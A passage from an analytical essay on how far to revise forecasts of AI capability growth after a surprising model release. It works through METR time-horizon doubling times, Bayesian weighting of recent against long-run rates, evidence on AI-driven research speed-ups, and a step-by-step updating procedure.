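This comparison somewhat favors the medium-length windows. The November estimate is a trend through many models, probably including most of those behind the January and February estimates, so some agreement was inevitable. The November estimate also can't show the exact rate in any one month, so horizons might briefly have doubled in about 45 days around the start of 2026. But that rate would still have been a poor basis for forecasting the rest of the year.

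The tentative estimate from March 2025 covered little more than a year and was based on six or seven models, so METR had good reason to distrust it. But it was closer to the doubling time over the next 20 months than the seven-month estimate based on six years of data. Growth had sped up in 2024, so most of the longer record described an earlier, slower period.

### How a long average hides a speed-up

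A doubling time averaged over many years can hide a change in the recent trend. The new tasks in METR's January update shortened the doubling time since 2023 but left the one since 2019 at 196 days. The longer estimate stayed the same partly because METR had not retested the models from before 2023, so the oldest points on the line did not move.

The same problem could now affect the trend since 2023. METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and most of the period since 2023 came before that change. Other companies may also have sped up less than Anthropic. The doubling time for the whole field could therefore look fairly stable even if one company has recently sped up a lot.

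An average taken over several years can be slow to show that progress has sped up. Suppose, as an invented example, that horizons have doubled every 120 days for years, then suddenly start doubling every 60 days. A forecaster calculates the average rate over the latest three years by comparing the horizons at the start and end of that period.

| Time since the speed-up | True doubling time | Three-year average |
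|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 60 days | 111 days |
| 6 months | 60 days | 103 days |
| 12 months | 60 days | 90 days |

Three months after growth doubles in speed, the three-year average doubling time has fallen by only 9 days, about as much as METR's estimate changed between January and February 2026. METR's January interval extended about 18% below its central estimate. With an interval that wide, the average would take about eight months to fall below the range around the old doubling time. By then, horizons would have grown about 17-fold, compared with the fourfold growth forecast from the old doubling time.

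## How far to move a forecast after a jump

Waiting for a long-run average to move can make a forecast most of a year late, but adopting the growth rate between the last two releases usually overshoots. Weighting the two rates by their reliability gives an estimate between them. After one surprising release, forecasters should often raise their estimate of current capability a good deal and their estimate of the growth rate only a little.

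### Updating the level and the rate separately

A trend forecast needs a level, which is how capable the best model is now, and a rate of growth. The local linear trend model, a standard tool for analyzing data over time, tracks both and lets both change. It has three equations:

level now = earlier level + rate × time passed + level shift

rate now = earlier rate + slope change

measured score = level now + measurement error

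The forecaster sees only the measured score, and has to decide in advance how large shifts, slope changes and measurement errors typically are. When a new model comes out, the forecaster compares its score with the forecast and divides the difference among these causes. Causes that usually produce larger differences get a larger share.

In the earlier invented example, the true rate is 0.25 doublings a month and each score has a standard error of 0.5 doublings. The last model had a measured horizon of 4 hours. The forecaster thinks the true rate could plausibly differ from 0.25 by about 0.08, and ignores level shifts for now. A model released two months later should have a horizon of 5.7 hours, but its measured horizon is 11.3 hours, one doubling higher than expected.

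Each of the two measurement errors contributes 0.5² = 0.25 to the variance of the surprise, and the uncertain rate, acting over two months, contributes (2 × 0.08)² = 0.0256. The total is 0.5256, so the forecaster attributes 48% of the surprise to the new model's measurement error. The forecaster treats the other 52% as real, which raises the estimated horizon from 5.7 to 8.1 hours. A faster rate accounts for only 4.9% of the surprise. That is 0.049 doublings over two months, which raises the rate from 0.25 to 0.274 doublings a month and shortens the doubling time from 4 months to about 3.65.

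| Forecast | Horizon now | Doubling time | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the new model | 5.7 hours | 4 months | 45 hours |
| Update level and rate | 8.1 hours | 3.65 months | 80 hours |
| Take the jump at face value | 11.3 hours | 1.3 months | 5,800 hours |

In the middle row, the higher level makes the one-year forecast 44% longer, and the faster rate adds another 22%. The faster rate matters more than the higher level only for forecasts nearly two years or more ahead.

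Allowing for level shifts strengthens the contrast. If one-off jumps of about half a doubling are common, 68% of the surprise goes into the estimate of the level, and the estimated doubling time falls only to 3.75 months.

### Weighting the recent rate against the long-run rate

The same update to the rate comes from a simpler formula, which needs only the two slopes:

w = t² / (t² + e²)

new rate = long-run rate + w × (recent rate − long-run rate)

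Here t is how much the true rate plausibly varies around its long-run value, and e is the standard error of the recent slope. The formula weights each source by one over its variance. If t and e are equal, the new rate is halfway between the long-run and recent slopes.

In the example, the recent rate is 0.75 doublings a month and e is 0.35, so w is 0.0064 / (0.0064 + 0.125), or about 5%. If four evenly spaced releases over eight months showed the same rate, e would fall to 0.084 and w would rise to 48%. The new rate would then be 0.49 doublings a month, a doubling time of about 2 months. Nearly all of the rise in w comes from the longer span, since two releases eight months apart would give a w of 45%.

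The answer depends heavily on t:

| t (doublings a month) | Two releases over 2 months: weight | New doubling time | Four releases over 8 months: weight | New doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1% | 3.9 months | 19% | 2.9 months |
| 0.08 | 5% | 3.65 months | 48% | 2.0 months |
| 0.16 | 17% | 3.0 months | 78% | 1.6 months |
| 0.25 | 33% | 2.4 months | 90% | 1.4 months |

Only the ratio of t to e matters, so halving the measurement error has the same effect as doubling t. The value of t has to come from history, because the new model's score can't supply it. METR's January estimates for models since 2019, 2023 and 2024 correspond to 0.16, 0.23 and 0.34 doublings a month. Their standard deviation is about 0.09, so 0.08 is a reasonable starting value for t. It may be too low, because the three periods overlap, which makes the estimates more alike than estimates from separate periods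 would be.

Data from 2026 allow a rough check. The gain from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 implied a doubling time of 58 days, compared with 129 days on METR's trend since 2023. The slope between the two models had a standard error of 0.43. With a t of 0.08, that slope gets a weight of 3%, which moves the forecast doubling time to about 124 days. METR's November estimate was 110 days, so it was right to ignore most of the jump.

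The formula would have done less well on Anthropic's own index. The last two releases before the forecast, including the April jump, implied a pace of 48 points a year, against an old pace of 15.5. With t set to 5 points a year, about a third of the old pace as in the example, the formula gives 24 points a year if the error in each score is one point and 18 if it is two. METR later found about 29. Both estimates were too low, but they were closer than 48.

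### Comparing two hypotheses

With a t of 0.08, a rate of 0.75, triple the long-run rate, is more than six standard deviations above it. Such a change is practically impossible under the formula, so even four consistent releases get only half the weight. A forecaster who thinks growth is usually steady but occasionally changes a lot should compare separate hypotheses instead.

Suppose that, before seeing the result, a forecaster gives a 10% chance that the rate has tripled from 0.25 to 0.75 and a 90% chance that it hasn't changed. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is if the rate tripled than if it stayed the same. The observed slope of 0.75 equals the tripled rate and is 1.41 standard errors above the old one. If the errors follow a bell curve, the likelihood ratio is e^(1.41²/2), or about 2.7. The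 odds of a tripling therefore rise from 1:9 to 2.7:9, and its probability rises from 10% to about 23%.

| Prior probability of a tripling | Error of 0.25 doublings per score | Error of 0.5 | Error of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 53% | 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 86% | 23% | 12% |
| 30% | 96% | 54% | 35% |

The size of the update also depends on which hypotheses the forecaster considers. A one-off jump of one doubling would explain the result just as well as a tripled rate. If the forecaster assigns prior probabilities of 10% to a tripled rate, 20% to a one-off jump and 70% to no change, the probability of a tripled rate rises only to 18%, and that of a one-off jump rises to 36%.

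If we again consider only two hypotheses, a third release two months later that gains another 1.5 doublings would raise the probability of a tripling to 86%. A gain of only half a doubling, as the old trend predicts, would lower it back to 10%.

Horizons grow 8-fold in a year at the old rate and 512-fold at the tripled rate. A 23% probability of the tripled rate leaves the median forecast close to 8-fold, but it moves the 80th percentile into the tripled-rate scenario, which now holds more than a fifth of the probability. The upper end of the forecast should therefore move much more than the middle, a difference that averaging the two rates would hide.

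### Reasons to move further

A known cause that should persist is a good reason to use a larger t or a higher prior. The reason is strongest if the forecaster identified the cause before seeing the score, since people can usually find an explanation for a jump afterward. In April, Anthropic credited its human researchers, but by November METR thought AI was the main cause. A forecaster who assumed in April that the cause Anthropic named would persist would have been right about faster growth partly by accident.

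AI assistance with research is the most important possible cause of faster progress because it could speed up its own improvement. Cotra compares a tenfold productivity gain to researchers living through ten days for every day in the outside world. If better models raise productivity further, a forecast that assumes the current rate continues will be too low, even if that rate is estimated correctly.

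This argument led some experienced forecasters to change their forecasts a lot. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's findings implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up at least that large by November. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher (roughly, an AI that a company would prefer to the best human researchers) before 2029. All of them now expect one in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development.

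A single observation can justify a large revision to a forecast. When something happens that a model gave a very low probability, the model becomes less credible. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident in a model that gives an outcome a 4% chance, and thinks the outcome has a 50% chance if the model is wrong. If the outcome occurs, the forecaster's confidence in the model should fall to 42%.

But treating the 1.7-fold speed-up as exact ignores METR's wide uncertainty, and the forecast also depends on which data the simulations have to match. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates were later, because the two figures together implied that the speed-up was growing more slowly than in most of the simulations they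 had first kept.

How far to revise a forecast also depends on what the forecaster already believed. Mowshowitz had already expected fast progress, so he made only minor changes after METR's report. Six weeks before that report, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had included an estimate that the speed-up was 1.5-fold or more. Forecasters who had already taken that estimate into account had less to learn from METR's report.

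Another argument is that time horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially. If an AI could do any task a person can, however long, its horizon would be infinite, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. Todd's suggestion that general skills carry over to much longer tasks is a version of this argument.

The argument gives no date, and the size of the effect is hard to estimate. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 4 / 0.1, or 40 months. The total would be 80 months with a 5% reduction and 20 months with a 20% reduction. No pair of releases could distinguish these cases, since the second doubling would take 3.8 months with a 5% reduction, 3.6 with 10% and 3.2 with 20%. Writing for METR, a main author of its original study thinks the argument is good but notes that changing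 this one parameter can move a forecast of automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

A reader of Todd's post questioned the skills version too, arguing that junior programmers who get good at projects lasting several weeks can't automatically lead a large project for years. If long work needs skills that short work doesn't teach, horizon growth need not speed up at all.

The harm from reacting late is a reason to act at a fairly low probability, but it doesn't make fast growth any more likely. Cotra's January forecast lasted seven weeks before *I underestimated AI capabilities again* withdrew it, and a company or government that had planned around it would have lost that time. If a precaution uses 1 unit of resources and would prevent a loss of 6, it is worth taking once the probability of the loss exceeds one in six, so a rise from 10% to 23% is enough to justify it. A forecaster who raises the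 probability to encourage caution, and then applies a cautious rule for acting on it, has counted the same concern twice.

### Reasons to move less

A company that is catching up can improve quickly without moving the frontier. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* compared Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity, the area where Mythos Preview attracted most attention. On CyberGym, a test that was not yet saturated, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Mythos Preview was almost exactly on the trend line. This is strong evidence against a large jump in the cybersecurity skill of the best model from any company.

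Catching up doesn't explain everything, because METR still found a ratio of 1.4 when it included all developers. Anthropic's own rate also matters for forecasts about Anthropic, since a company that has caught up may go on to lead. The right amount to move a forecast can therefore differ between one company and the field.

The same thing can happen within a company. dprkay fitted a slope of 34.8 points a year to Anthropic's Opus models, compared with 27 to 29 for the larger Mythos models. The two slopes can't both continue for long, because the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. Opus models may be improving partly because Anthropic can train them on Mythos outputs. That training would stop helping as the gap closed. If so, extending the Opus slope would overestimate future growth.

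Another reason for restraint is that the jump may have come from a one-off increase in model size, which Todd also proposed. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, took this view in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode recorded in July. He points out that progress seemed to return to its old rate over the two months leading up to Claude Mythos 5, even though Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for research.

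That reading had the same weakness as the alarm in April. Over two months, growth rates of 29 and 15 points a year produce a difference of only 2.3 points, which measurement error can easily hide. Wiblin acknowledged that two data points so close together could not settle the question, and results from the later internal models suggested the opposite.

Wiblin expects companies to train a new largest-ever model every year or two, with a similar jump each time. If so, these jumps are part of the long-run trend. A 5.8-point jump every two years adds an average of 2.9 points a year, and one every year adds 5.8. The right rate for a long-term forecast is therefore lower than the rate measured across a jump but higher than the rate measured only between jumps.

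People also hear most about the releases that surprise them. The two-hypothesis calculation assumed that the forecaster chose the pair of models in advance. Suppose instead that five companies each release a pair, and the forecaster hears only about the fastest, which shows a rate of 0.75. If the question is whether one of the five companies has tripled its rate, the probability stays at about 10% instead of rising to 23%, because luck alone often produces one such result among five pairs. If a tripling would have affected all five companies, the probability falls below 3%, because the fastest pair would then probably have shown an even higher rate.

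Forecasters can avoid this problem by choosing which releases to use as the next test before they see the results. Those results need no correction of this kind, however much attention they get.

### How Todd's indicators turned out

In April 2026, Todd listed five things to watch over the next three months. An indicator is useful if a faster trend would affect it differently than a one-off jump would, and the five vary a good deal in this respect.

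Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon was the most specific test. Todd expected it to be about six hours if the jump on Anthropic's index carried over to METR's tasks. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives just over three hours. That is about half what Todd expected, but about three times the one hour that Todd gave for Opus 4.6 two months earlier. The result weakened the case for a jump as large as six months of progress, but it didn't show that growth had been ordinary. Both models' horizons also depend on the slopes of METR's fitted curves, which are imprecise.

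Todd also asked whether the next one or two big releases from any company would be above trend on Epoch AI's public index. GPT-5.5 Pro, released later in April, was only about one point above Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, judging by the gap between the index's two trend lines. In June, METR judged Mythos 5 to be roughly on trend as well. This indicator therefore favored a one-off jump by July, but by November, evidence from Anthropic's internal models favored faster growth, at least within that company.

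Three months was too short for this indicator to reliably show the rise in Anthropic's growth rate, which was about 14 points a year. If each score has an error of two points, two releases need to be almost five months apart to give an even chance of detecting a change that size.

Anthropic's revenue kept growing at the faster pace through the latest available figures. Todd calculated that it had grown at an annualized rate of 81-fold in the first three months of the year, and doubted that this could last. Wiblin reports that by May, annualized revenue was $47 billion and growth over the latest three months had reached an annualized rate of 116-fold. Combined revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic was also growing faster than in 2025, so Anthropic's growth did not come only from taking OpenAI's customers.

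These revenue growth rates are also measured over short periods. If Anthropic's continued, its revenue would equal the world's current economic output in early 2028. Revenue also depends on how quickly businesses adopt existing tools, so its growth can speed up long after capability growth does, or without any change in how fast models improve.

The cost of a given amount of computing power had fallen by about 30% a year, then rose 30% in four months. By July, according to Wiblin, renting Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, cost 50% more than in December. Todd reasoned that companies will pay more for chips as the AI workers running on them become more valuable. The price increase therefore suggests that AI had become more useful, but a shortage of chips also raises prices. The increase is better evidence of how capable AI had become than of how fast it was improving.

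Better estimates of staff productivity took longest to arrive. They mattered most because they bear directly on whether AI is speeding up AI research. In April, the main evidence was the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Redwood Research objected in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that almost nothing was public about the survey or what the figure meant. Todd passed on an estimate by Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt that the true gain was about 1.6-fold, enough to raise the overall pace of progress by only about 20%.

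In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. People also tend to misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's early-2025 experiment, programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had sped them up. In a February update, METR (2026) said a real speed-up was likely by early 2026 but that it could not measure it well. METR had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it was hard to record the time of programmers who ran several AI agents at once.

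Kwa (2026) tried a less direct method in July. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If the new code was as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model Kwa tried implied that researchers were more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagreed. Wiblin's account of the same figures suggests one reason for caution. Extra code becomes less valuable as other parts of research start to delay the work.

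A randomized experiment is more convincing. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026), participants had eight hours to make a language model's training program run faster. METR randomly gave them either Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which was released four months after Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

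If Opus 4.6 already made researchers twice as productive, as Anthropic's staff said in February, a further 1.8-fold gain would bring the total to 3.6-fold. That is close to the fourfold gain staff reported for Mythos Preview, a model in the same class as Fable 5. But the doubling is self-reported, and the experiment was a small pilot on one task, making a program faster, which is the kind of well-defined task that suits AI best. The experiment makes the April survey more believable but doesn't confirm it.

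### A procedure for the next jump

Most of this can be done in an afternoon with a spreadsheet.

1. Decide what to forecast: one company or the whole field, public models or internal ones, and which scale and kind of date to use. Do this before looking at the new score if possible.

2. Fit a trend to two or three years of earlier models and write down the score it predicts for the new model's date. Include the error of the prediction.

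3. Subtract the prediction from the measured score. Move the estimate of current capability by the share of the surprise that measurement error probably doesn't explain. With the errors in the example, that is about half.

4. Calculate the recent slope and its error, e. Choose t from how much the rate has varied in the past, then use w to combine the two slopes. Repeat with t half as large and twice as large. If the forecast changes a lot, report the range. With enough earlier releases, it is worth testing each t on them in order, as Epoch AI did with its growth curves, to see which would have predicted best.

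5. Give prior probabilities to at least three explanations: no change, a one-off jump and a faster trend. Update them with the new score, and correct for having noticed this release because it was surprising.

6. Look for evidence that doesn't come from the same score, such as other companies' models, training compute or experiments on staff productivity. Use it to adjust the probabilities once. A model's high price and its reported size, for example, may be one piece of evidence if people inferred the size from the price.

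7. Publish the main scenario and the fast one with their probabilities, and write down what the next releases should score under each. Set a date to check, at least five months away for a doubling of the rate on an index like Anthropic's.

8. When new releases arrive, start again from the original prior and use all the scores together. Treating each gain as separate evidence counts the middle model's error twice. In the two-hypothesis example, a second gain of 1.5 doublings would then raise the probability of a tripling to only 45%, when the correct figure is 86%.
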